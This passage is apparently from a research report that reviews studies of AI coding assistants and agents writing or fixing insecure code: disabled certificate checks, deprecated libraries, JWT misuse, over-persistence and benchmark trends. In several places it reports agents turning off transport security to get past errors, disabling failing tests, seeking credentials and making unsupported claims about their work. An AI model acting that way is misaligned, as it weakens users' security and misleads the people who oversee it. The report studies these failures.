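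Some of these cases may have an innocent cause. The container simulated the errors by intercepting web traffic through a proxy, and this kind of proxy presents its own certificates. If some of the agents' tools did not trust those certificates, the agents would have met real certificate errors as well as the missing page. Turning off the certificate check would still have been unsafe, but it would have been a response to a relevant error.

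Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found unsafe behavior at all of them. The model generally weakened transport security more often as effort increased. This weakening also became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. If ignorance of certificates were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. But a more capable model is also better at finding and running alternative commands, so its greater skill could produce the same trend without any change in what training rewarded. These comparisons also rest on fewer runs, 84 for each combination of model and agent program.

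A test with Claude Opus 4.8 more directly varied the pressure to finish. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it keeps working until it reaches a goal the user has set. The researchers counted 52 unsafe behaviors of medium or high severity in 40 runs with this mode on, and 39 in 40 runs of the same tasks with it off. The samples are small, but both conditions used the same model, so differences in training cannot explain the increase.

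### Whether agents stop when they cannot proceed

If an agent's behavior is geared to finishing, it should have trouble stopping when it cannot finish properly. Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Each task was solvable until the researchers changed the environment, for example by making the source code read-only or removing a library that the agent could not install. They recorded 19,371 runs across eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

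The measure depends on finding the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs outside help. An import error alone is not sufficient evidence that a library is unavailable, because the agent might be able to install it. The evidence becomes sufficient once an attempt to install it has failed. Fixed rules, not a language model, identified this step from the agent's commands and their output. Chen and colleagues then counted the valid tool calls the agent made afterward:

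share of remaining steps used = calls after sufficient evidence ÷ (80 − step at which the evidence became sufficient)

When an obstacle needed outside help, agents had enough evidence to recognize this after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls, about 54% of their remaining steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a read-only folder. By step 5 it had enough evidence that only someone with higher privileges could restore access, but it kept working until it ran out of steps, disabling the failing test along the way.

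The models differed greatly. The first column of figures below is the success rate on the same tasks without an obstacle, and the other three are for obstacles that needed outside help.

| Model | Tasks solved with no obstacle | Reached the limit | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0.0% | 11.1 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0.0% | 10.5 | 0.4% |
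| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 56.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 59.5 | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 66.0 | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 67.9 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 21.9 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 14.6 | 0.0% |

An unsafe request here means a command that tampers with the project's tests or tries to get passwords or other credentials, even if the system refuses it. Every run with an unsafe request included at least one after the evidence was sufficient, which supports the idea that agents turn to bad solutions once the good ones have failed. But most of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 18% involved passwords, so the figure is weak evidence about disabled tests.

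Chen and colleagues argue that over-persistence leads to unsafe workarounds. Differences between models only partly support this. Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in nine runs out of ten but rarely made an unsafe request, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped on its own but made unsafe requests in about 4% of runs. Persistence and tampering with safeguards seem to be partly separate traits.

They also attribute over-persistence to training that rewards completing tasks, but this is an inference, because they compared already trained models and did not vary the training. If rewarding completion always had this effect, the share of runs that reached the limit would be unlikely to range from 0% to 90% among models built for similar work.

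### Commands, graders and the surrounding software

Most of this evidence concerns commands that an agent runs, not code that it gives to a programmer. A command that skips the certificate check affects one download, while `verify=False` in a finished program affects every connection that line makes until somebody removes it. Jha and colleagues counted unsafe advice to the user separately. In 480 runs with a missing page, GPT-5 gave such advice in 7 and weakened transport security in 70.

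In the same study, however, GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in 42 of 72 runs when the obstacle was a file that the agent had no permission to read. This case is more like the login token example, because a working safeguard causes the error and the suggested fix is to loosen that safeguard. Some of the advice may have been reasonable, since users are often entitled to change the permissions on their own files.

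The Cornell figures also depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4 mini, the language model that graded the runs. Human experts agreed with its labels for 96.5% of a sample of 260 behaviors, and with its severity ratings for 89%. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 150 runs in which GPT-5.4 mini had found a meltdown, and agreed in 82% of them. If the same share of all 1,297 runs held up, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 53%. That would still be a majority, though the boundary between medium and low severity is a matter of judgment.

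The differences between agent programs are harder to explain by training alone. The same model, GPT-5, weakened transport security in 31% of the missing-page runs in Claw Code and 3% of those in Codex, so the instructions and tools around the model must have a large effect. But Codex made false or unsupported claims in 80 of its 120 missing-page runs. Such claims include stating without evidence that a file does not exist.

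Chen and colleagues changed the software around their agents by adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The agents could already end a task and mark the result as unverified. Among runs with sufficient evidence of an obstacle that needed outside help, the share that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. With the tool, however, agents gave up in ten runs on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. The smallest Qwen model used the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it was needed.

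The models had the same training with and without the tool, so any tendency left by training was easy to redirect in most cases. An assistant in a chat window has always had a similar option, because it can ask a question instead of suggesting a fix.

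## The view that assistants repeat human habits and do no worse

Programmers were turning off certificate checks long before ChatGPT. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Georgiev and colleagues, who found software that bypassed these checks in payment gateways and mobile banking apps. On this view, assistants learned such shortcuts from people's code, and people take them because many libraries are hard to use safely.

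On this view, an assistant's error rate means little by itself. Without an assistant, the programmer would have written the code from memory or copied it from a forum, and that code might have had the same fault.

### Misuse in code written by people

Egele and colleagues (2013) ran an automatic checker on 11,748 Android apps and found at least one misuse of a cryptographic library in 10,327 of them (88%), according to *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026). Misuse means calling a security library in a way that defeats the protection it should give. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 69 studies, cites later work with similar results, which found misuse in nearly 95% of ten thousand Android apps and 72% of more than two thousand Java projects on GitHub.

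These are shares of whole apps and projects, and a large program has many chances to contain at least one mistake. In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) looked at smaller units, 213 sequences of cryptographic calls from 42 Java projects on GitHub. They found rules for correct use that covered 206 of the sequences, corrected each one by those rules, and compared it with the original. Of these 206 sequences, 123 (59.7%) contained at least one misuse.

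Some of these misuses were minor. A common one was converting text to bytes without specifying the encoding. This can make an integrity check fail, but the researchers judged that it does not currently lead to serious attacks. The sample was also small, and the researchers made the corrections by hand.

People are also slow to replace outdated calls. In *An Empirical Study of API Stability and Adoption in the Android Ecosystem*, McDonnell, Ray and Kim (2013) found that developers eventually upgraded only 22% of the outdated calls in the Android apps studied. Assistants trained on public code therefore learn from programs whose developers mostly left such calls in place.

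### What a library does by default

Libraries may be partly to blame. In Java, a programmer can ask for encryption with `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, which specifies a strong method but not how to apply it to long messages. The standard library then defaults to a mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Insecure defaults of this kind were the second most common misuse that Tony and colleagues found. Documentation can add to the problem. The 2023 review describes misuses in the sample code of a login library's documentation, much like the PyJWT sample that turns off the expiry check.

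The Copilot study by Mousavi and colleagues tests the role of defaults more directly. GitHub Copilot is a code assistant that works inside the programmer's editor, and the study used a version running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers hired 44 professional developers, who each completed one Java task with Copilot and a different one without it. One task was to open a TLS connection to a server. All 44 solutions worked, but none was fully secure.

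| Fault in the TLS task | Java's default | Without Copilot (22 solutions) | With Copilot (22 solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any certificate | Checks certificates | 2 | 1 |
| Does not check the server's name | No check unless the programmer adds it | 22 | 22 |
| Uses an old TLS version or names none | May allow an old version | 19 | 18 |

Copilot made almost no difference in any row, while the library's default made a large difference. Nearly everyone kept the certificate check that was already on, and nobody added the name check that was off. This strongly supports the view that library design matters more than who or what writes the code.

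However, the researchers had already installed the server's certificate on every machine, so the default check passed and the developers had no certificate error to get rid of. The experiment shows that people and Copilot mostly leave the check alone when it passes, but it doesn't show what either does when the check fails and stops the program.

### Models and Stack Overflow in July 2026

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, July 2026) compared code from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with human answers to the same 31 programming tasks. Of the 528 samples, 411 came from the models and 117 from Stack Overflow answers with positive scores. ChatGPT was not among the models.

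Rashidi scored the samples by searching their text for patterns associated with secure or insecure code:

security score = share of secure patterns present − share of insecure patterns present

On a scale from −1 to 1, models averaged 0.40 and human answers averaged 0.12. Models did especially well at checking JWTs. The table combines results for Python, JavaScript and Go, and its counts were calculated from the published rates.

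| Pattern in code that checks a JWT | Human answers (20) | Model samples (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the signature | 13 (65%) | 41 (95%) |
| Fixes the signing method | 7 (35%) | 26 (60%) |
| Checks the expiry time | 6 (30%) | 38 (88%) |

A server should accept only the signing methods it expects, because a JWT's header names the method and whoever sends the token can write anything there. Models usually included this restriction in Python and Go, but in only 1 of 14 JavaScript samples.

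The human figures may be too low. PyJWT checks expiry by default, so a short answer that calls `decode()` can be safe without mentioning expiry. The models' samples averaged 50 lines of code and the human answers 14, so the models had more room to include each pattern. Many highly rated answers are also years old, so they are a poor guide to what programmers write today.

On three other kinds of task, the models were level or worse. OAuth lets an app use someone's account at another service without learning the password. Server-side request forgery is an attack in which a user gives a program a web address and the program fetches something from an internal server that the user could not reach. Session cookies keep a user signed in to a website. These are the scores in Python, with the human scores calculated from the published rates:

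| Task | Model samples | Human answers | Models' score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a JWT | 17 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Log in with OAuth | 18 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Fetch an address supplied by a user | 12 | 2 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Set up a session cookie | 14 | 3 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The models' scores on cookies depend heavily on the formula. Most of their samples set at least some of the three recommended protections, while none of the three human answers set any. But 11 of the 14 model samples contained a secret key written into the code, usually as a placeholder, and the formula gives that fault as much weight as all three protections together. The human answers scored zero because they had neither the protections nor the key. A placeholder key is dangerous if nobody replaces it, but it is hard to call the human answers safer.

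The same thing happened with OAuth, where all 18 model samples used PKCE, a safeguard against stolen login codes, and none of the seven human answers did. A third of the model samples had a secret in the code. The models' weakness in fetching addresses looks more genuine, since half of their samples fetched any address the user supplied without checking it, but there were only two human answers to compare them with.

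A few of Rashidi's patterns come closer to an insecure fix, because they loosen a check that is on by default. Browsers stop a page on one site from reading data from another, and a programmer can remove the resulting error by allowing every site, which is sometimes right for public data. Six of 24 human answers (25%) and 13 of 41 model samples (32%) allowed every site. One of those human answers had a score of 375 on Stack Overflow. One of eight human answers and none of 12 model samples turned off the protection against forged requests in Spring, a Java framework. In the Python token task, one of 17 model samples and none of the eight human answers accepted unsigned tokens or turned verification off. In these small samples, models and people look about equal.

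The most important limit is that Rashidi asked for new code. A programmer with an expired-token error already has code that checks expiry, and a model that would include this check in a new program may still remove it to clear the error. Rashidi also ran a repair test, but told the models that the code had a security vulnerability and did not compare their repairs with human ones.

### An earlier comparison with ChatGPT

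Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared Stack Overflow with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They took Java security questions from 2008 to 2017, gave ChatGPT the full text of each and scanned both sets of answers with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner. This produced 108 pairs of snippets that compiled without changes.

CodeQL found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's snippets, about 18% fewer than the 302 in the human ones. But 87 of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one vulnerability, compared with 83 of the human snippets, and the average number per snippet did not differ significantly. ChatGPT's lower total came largely from using weak encryption methods less often.

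ChatGPT and the forum were nearly level on the faults this report covers. Faulty certificate validation appeared 13 times in ChatGPT's code and 12 times in human code, and obsolete functions appeared 19 and 15 times. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys into the code more often, 36 times to 20, the same weakness that Rashidi found in newer models. The questions all concerned security, so the counts are weak evidence about everyday code. They suggest that a version of ChatGPT less capable than today's models was already no worse than the forum on certificates and obsolete functions.

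### Two user studies with different conclusions

Comparing answers leaves out the programmer, who can correct a bad suggestion or make a good one worse. Two studies from 2022 tested people with and without an assistant, using versions of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, not the later agent program of the same name.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 participants an AI assistant and had 14 work without one. Most were students. They had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers discarded because its wording was too vague. The table shows the share of answers that were secure, including some that did not work correctly.

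| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks, and the researchers considered the C results inconclusive. Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points, so these differences are uncertain. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for differences in background, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

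In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked 58 participants, nearly all students, to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and gave half of them an assistant. Three researchers then read all the code for security bugs without knowing which group had written it. The team concluded that the assisted group's rate of severe bugs was at most 10% higher than the other group's.

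That conclusion is narrower than a finding that the assistant had no effect. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether any harm stayed below 10%, a limit they borrowed from medical research because software security has no agreed figure. Perry and colleagues tested for a difference between the groups. A small increase in bugs would be consistent with both studies.

The tasks probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. In C, the typical danger is a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and people often make these errors without an assistant. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended more on choosing a suitable library and using it properly, and Codex often chose badly. For signing a message, it tended to suggest libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. Perry and colleagues also note that their C task, like the other study, gave mixed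 results, and that they used a more powerful model.

The participants differed less, since both studies relied mainly on students. But Sandoval and colleagues recruited from courses on operating systems and application security, gave participants two weeks and supplied tests. Perry's participants had less time and worked in three languages, including some they hardly knew. One participant wrote that they were "VERY weak" at JavaScript and trusted the machine to know more.

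The Python and JavaScript tasks more closely resemble working with a login token or a certificate check, because the danger in both cases comes from how the programmer uses a library. Neither study had participants fix an error raised by a built-in check. Both used models that are more than four years old, so the studies are better evidence of how people treat suggestions than of how good current suggestions are.

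### Equal error rates and unequal risk

Suppose that assistants and people do misuse libraries equally often. The number of faults that reach users still depends on how much code people produce and how carefully they check it:

faults released = programs written × faults per program × share of faults that review misses

An assistant can increase the number of faults without raising the error rate, by helping developers write more programs and get more of them working. In the Copilot study, the TLS task took 26 minutes on average without the assistant and 14 minutes with it. Developers who spent all the saved time on similar tasks would write about 1.9 times as many programs and, at the same error rate, release about 1.9 times as many faults. In the OAuth task, every program that the researchers checked was insecure, with or without Copilot. But 20 of 22 developers produced a working program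 with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that were ready to use.

The shopping-list study shows a smaller effect. The assisted group wrote 281 lines on average and the unassisted group wrote 248, so at the same rate of bugs per line, the assisted group would have about 13% more bugs. The difference in length was not statistically significant, and some of the extra lines were functions the unassisted group had not finished.

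People may also check an assistant's code less carefully. Perry and colleagues asked participants how secure they thought their answers were, and the group with the assistant was more confident on average on every task. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Participants who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more, with an average trust rating of 4.0 on the file task, compared with 1.5 among those who wrote secure code. People who know less about security may both trust the assistant more and make more errors, so this does not prove that trust caused the mistakes.

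The professionals in the Copilot study showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Across both tasks, eight developers recognized that code they had written without Copilot was insecure, and three recognized that code they had written with it was insecure. The difference was not statistically significant, and most people in both conditions missed the problem.

Someone who favors the third explanation could answer that programmers never checked borrowed code very well. Perry and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fischer and colleagues, who found code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps. Of those apps, 97.9% had a vulnerability in the copied code. An assistant may add little risk if it replaces this kind of copying, but a lot if it replaces careful reading of the documentation.

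Some developers might also use the time an assistant saves to check its code, as Sandoval and colleagues suggest. In the Copilot study, few developers used the assistant itself for this. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot, although the researchers had told them all to expect a security evaluation.

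## How often it happens, and whether newer models do it less

If outdated training text causes most of these faults, they should become rarer in models trained on newer code. If training rewards whatever removes an error, newer models may switch off checks at least as often as older ones. If the main cause is insecure defaults in libraries, the faults should persist wherever the safe choice requires an extra step the user didn't ask for.

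### GPT-4 on 48 Java tasks

The closest measurement for ChatGPT is a test of GPT-4 by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. The researchers wrote three tasks for each of 16 jobs, such as encrypting text, opening a TLS connection and signing in with a Google account. They gave GPT-4 each of the 48 tasks 30 times, with no instruction about security, and collected 1,440 answers.

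Of these, 1,057 contained a program that compiled, and in 946 of those GPT-4 used a suitable, current library. The researchers examined nearly all of the 946, using a scanner for some libraries and reading the code for the rest. They found misuse in about 70% of the programs they examined. On 23 of the tasks, every program they examined contained misuse.

That rate covers only the code, not the accompanying explanation. In some answers, GPT-4 used MD5, an obsolete way of computing a short fingerprint of data, in the code but recommended the safer SHA-256 in the explanation. A programmer who copied the code without reading the explanation would have missed the fix.

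Many people use the first answer they get. GPT-4's first answers were valid and secure on all three tasks for only two of the 16 jobs, which were computing such fingerprints and generating random numbers.

### Certificate and name checks

Three of the jobs concerned TLS. The counts below combine the three tasks for each job.

| Job | Programs that compiled | Programs examined | Programs with misuse |
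|---|---|---|---|
| Open a TLS connection | 76 | 76 | 76 (100%) |
| Check the server's name | 63 | 45 | 23 (51%) |
| Check the server's certificate | 66 | 27 | 27 (100%) |

All 76 programs that opened a connection failed to check the server's name, a check Java does not make by default for this kind of connection. Mousavi and colleagues list no faulty certificate checks in these programs. GPT-4 seems to have left Java's defaults unchanged, as nearly all the developers did in the same team's later Copilot study.

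The results were very different when the task was to write the certificate check. Java already has a working check, but GPT-4 replaced it with its own, and most of its versions were empty functions that accept any certificate. Those programs would have been safer without the requested code. This has the same effect as an insecure fix, although here there was no error to remove.

The 100% rate for certificates may be too high. It excludes 39 of the 66 programs because those programs did not use the part of Java meant for custom certificate checks. Some of them may have relied on Java's built-in check, which would have been safe. If all 39 were safe, the rate would be 41%. The same calculation for the name check gives 37%.

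### Deprecated libraries in the Android tasks

Mousavi and colleagues counted a deprecated library as a wrong choice and left programs that used one out of the 70%. Deprecated libraries were a common choice in two tasks, both for Android phones.

One job was to let users log in with a fingerprint. Google deprecated its original fingerprint library in 2018. Only 9 of the 31 programs that compiled used the replacement, and most of the others used the old library. The other was to check that nobody had tampered with an app or device. None of the 23 programs that compiled used Google's current library, Play Integrity, and most used its predecessor, which Google deprecated in 2023. These were the three tasks on which GPT-4 never chose a current library.

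GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, which can explain the second result but not the first, because the fingerprint library had been deprecated for about three years by then. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's choices reflect how often each library appears in public code. This fits the stronger form of the knowledge explanation, in which the amount of old code matters as well as the cutoff date. But the numbers are small, and the study tested only these two replacements.

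### GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 on the same jobs

Two years later, *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reused 12 of the 16 jobs to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model wrote 1,080 programs without security guidance and additional programs with it. Guidance lowered the misuse rates, and the results below are for the programs written without it. A program is valid if it compiled and used the required part of Java.

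| | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 1,019 | 973 |
| Valid programs with misuse | 373 (36.6%) | 569 (58.5%) |
| Valid programs without detected misuse, as a share of all attempts | 59.8% | 37.4% |

The fall in the headline misuse rate from 70% to 36.6% is not a like-for-like comparison, because Lu and colleagues left out the Google sign-in and Android jobs, in which every GPT-4 program examined had a misuse. On the 12 shared jobs, GPT-4's results add up to about 580 programs with misuse out of 880, or 66%.

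The researchers also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. This makes the comparison fairer because GPT-4 had no such step, but people who use GPT-5.5 with reasoning on may get better code. The wording of the requests also differed. One researcher reviewed all the programs for a fixed list of 13 misuses, so a program with "no detected misuse" may still be insecure.

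A fall from 66% to 37% is still large, and the choice of jobs cannot explain it. GPT-5.5 probably misuses these libraries less often than GPT-4 did. Llama 3.3, which also came out after GPT-4, did only slightly better than GPT-4 overall and worse on some jobs. The table shows the eight jobs on which Llama's rate was 0% or 100%. GPT-4's rates combine the three tasks for each job.

| Job | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
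|---|---|---|
| Encrypt with a public key | 24% | 0% |
| Sign a message | 55% | 0% |
| Encrypt with a shared key | 100% | 100% |
| Create a code that reveals tampering | 95% | 100% |
| Turn a password into an encryption key | 86% | 100% |
| Open a TLS connection | 100% | 100% |
| Check the server's name | 51% | 100% |
| Check the server's certificate | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's programs for public-key encryption, signing and random numbers contained no misuse. All 373 of its faulty programs came from the other nine tasks, where about half of the valid programs were faulty. Lu and colleagues say substantial risks remain in turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections.

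Public-key encryption and signing were the two jobs on which both newer models had no misuse. GPT-4's only misuse there was choosing keys that were too short. Programmers once considered those lengths safe, so they are common in old code, but a model trained on newer code can learn to use longer keys. In contrast, a program that opens a TLS connection needs a name check that Java leaves out and the request did not mention. Newer training text seems to help more with outdated values than with missing steps, but this is an inference from results for three models, since neither team varied the training text.

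GPT-5.5 also had trouble with the name and certificate checks, producing valid programs in 69% and 64% of attempts. These two tasks account for all but one of its 61 invalid programs. As with GPT-4, some of the invalid programs may have left Java's own checks in place.

### Cryptographic code in Rust

Elsayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder to write programs that encrypt and decrypt text by one of two standard methods. The programs were in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler, and only 56 of the 240 compiled. The researchers' own checker flagged 32 of those (57%).

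All 32 used `unwrap()`, a shortcut that stops the program if an operation fails. If someone tampers with an encrypted message, the decryption function reports a failure and `unwrap()` crashes the program. An attacker could exploit this to take a service offline, but the program does not accept the altered message. An insecure fix instead lets the program keep running and accept what it should refuse.

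Only two programs had a critical flaw. One contained a fixed encryption key, and the other used the same nonce twice. A nonce is a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key.

The checker found no deprecated functions, but it was unlikely to find many. Its rule mainly covers functions that the library's developers have already removed, and a program that calls a removed function does not compile. About 41% of the 184 programs that failed to compile called functions that did not exist. The compiler catches these mistakes before the program runs, but it accepts deprecated functions that still work.

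The models sometimes applied the correct rule with functions that did not exist. When the request made them first answer three questions, including how to generate keys and nonces securely, only 4 of 60 programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 after a plain request. Among the failures, 82% called nonexistent functions, often ones that would have been a sensible way to apply the rule.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the checking tool. One checker gave the same 56 programs a flaw rate of 57%. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, raised two warnings about them, both false alarms, leaving a flaw rate of 0%.

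### Unverified tokens in ordinary Java programs

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 programming tasks to each of five models and scanned all the resulting Java programs with SonarQube. Most of the programs had nothing to do with security. The three researchers work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube. The counts in this table are the published percentages multiplied by the published totals.

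| Model | All vulnerabilities | Certificate check missing | JWT signature not verified | Deprecated or obsolete functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 141 | 4 | 0 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 116 | 5 | 0 | 143 |
| GPT-4o | 112 | 3 | 0 | 103 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 123 | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 67 | 2 | 1 | 144 |

SonarQube classifies deprecated functions as a maintenance problem, so the first column excludes them. Unverified JWT signatures made up at most 1.49% of any model's vulnerabilities. That highest share came from OpenCoder-8B, a small open model, and represents one vulnerability out of 67.

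Few of these 22,210 programs had this fault, but most of the tasks were general exercises, so the low share doesn't show how often a model leaves out the check when it writes code for login tokens. OpenCoder's one failure would be an error rate of 10% if 10 of the 4,442 tasks involved reading a token, but 0.2% if 500 did. The researchers do not report how many did.

The share would also fall if a model handled tokens no better but made more mistakes of other kinds. This category covers only the signature, so it would not include a program that sets `verify_exp` to false.

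Sonar's figures for deprecated functions have a similar limitation. They amount to two or three findings per 100 programs, far below the deprecated usage rates of 25% to 37% that Wang and colleagues measured. The results are compatible because Sonar's figures cover all programs, including the many that needed neither an old function nor its replacement.

The study directly compares one model with its successor. Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly fewer deprecated calls than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it wrote 29% more code, so its rate per line was about 27% lower. This improvement comes from only one pair of models, and the tasks were not chosen to test knowledge of library changes.

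### Average pass rates in 2025 and 2026

The longest series of results comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. In July 2025, it reported that AI-generated code introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of cases, an average pass rate of 55% (Veracode, 2025). A year later, its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gave an average of 56%. On October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

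According to the October announcement, the 73% score beat the previous high of 68%, set by GPT-5.5 in July. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by one point in about a year. The benchmark had 80 tasks in 2025, which made a single task worth more than one point.

Each task gives a model an ordinary programming request, with no mention of security, that it could answer with or without a particular flaw. There are four kinds of flaw. The first is weak cryptography. In SQL injection, a user's input changes a command sent to a database. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs code that somebody has submitted as text. In log injection, a user's input creates false entries in a program's records. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the pass rates for each:

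| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The simple average of these rates rose by only about one point, from 49.3% to 50.4%, while the headline figure rose by six. Vonk could not reconcile the two, and points out that the company may weight the categories in a way it has not published. The company also tested 18 models in October, up from 11 in July. Adding newer and stronger models could have raised the average, which would still be evidence that newer models are safer. But one would then expect most of the gain to appear in the four categories too.

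Vonk says models got better at preventing cross-site scripting because the fix is usually the same small change. Many modern web libraries make this change by default, so a model can learn it from recent code. Preventing log injection, by contrast, requires following a piece of input through the whole program. In the Java results, the models similarly improved at choosing a key length but not at adding a missing step.

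Java had the lowest pass rate of the four languages in July, 30% compared with 63% for Python. The misuse rates in the Java studies, 37% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for GPT-4, may therefore be higher than the same models' rates would be in Python, the language of the login token example.

Reasoning also seems to help. In the July report, Veracode found an average pass rate of 56% for models that reason before answering and 51% for the others. The gap was wider among OpenAI's GPT-5 models. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* gives 70% and above for those that reason and 52% for GPT-5-chat, which does not. GPT-5.5's 36.6% misuse rate was measured with reasoning off, so it could be too high for people who leave reasoning on, but nobody has repeated that test with reasoning.

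The four flaws don't include disabled checks or deprecated functions. Weak cryptography comes closest, since it often means using a method that was once standard. The pass rate for weak cryptography was already 86% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), so it has hardly changed this year.

### Code that works and code that is secure

A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report that measured both function and security. Checkmarx, an application security company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

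Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, while an earlier generation had solved 44% to 61%. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to bring out, so each model must have produced working code with that flaw on at least 47% of the tasks.

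These tasks were built around known dangers, so the figures do not apply to everyday code. Most of the insecure answers were working programs, so a programmer who judged suggestions only by running them would have accepted those answers.

### The rate that nobody has measured

A general vulnerability rate is not a rate of disabled checks. A model could fail nearly every log injection task and never turn off a certificate check. Another could pass all of these benchmarks and still set `verify_exp` to false whenever a programmer reports an expired token. The relevant measure would be:

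insecure fix rate = answers that disable the check ÷ requests to fix an error raised by a working check

None of the studies in this section measures how often assistants suggest fixes that switch off security checks, because all of them tested assistants on writing new code. No published study appears to have tested assistants on programs stopped by a working expiry or certificate check and counted how many of the suggested repairs turned the check off.

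The closest results come from quite different situations, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. GPT-4 got the certificate check wrong in all 27 of the examined programs that used a custom one. In the Copilot study the default check passed, and in the Cornell study agents were running commands after errors such as a missing web page.

The trends also differ. Misuse in new Java code fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, but in the Cornell tests, agents weakened transport security more often with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. A newer model may write safer programs from scratch but also be quicker to bypass a safeguard when an error blocks its progress. The improvement in new code is therefore weak evidence that insecure fixes have become rarer.

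## Whether telling the assistant it is wrong fixes the error

A bad first answer does less harm if the programmer notices the fault and the assistant corrects it. In the login token example, the programmer might reply "that only turns off the expiry check", or just "it still fails". Researchers have compared detailed and vague replies like these, mostly on ordinary bugs. They have also studied what happens to secure code when an assistant revises it many times.

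### Why an error can return after a correction

When a programmer corrects the assistant in a chat, the software adds the message to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model, including the original code and the failed answers. The model then predicts a reply to this longer text in the same way as before, because the correction does not retrain it.

An assistant that is told it is wrong can repeat the same error for several reasons. The faulty code is still in the conversation, and models tend to continue the patterns they find there. A message such as "it still fails" rules out one answer but doesn't identify the cause. The correction also does not change what the model learned in training, so an old function name that was the most likely choice the first time may still be.

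Researchers have tested the effect of earlier errors by adding them to conversations or deleting them. They have tested the effect of information by comparing vague messages with detailed ones. The evidence on learned preferences is less direct, because Wang and colleagues measured how strongly models favored old functions in a first answer, but not whether a correction reversed the preference.

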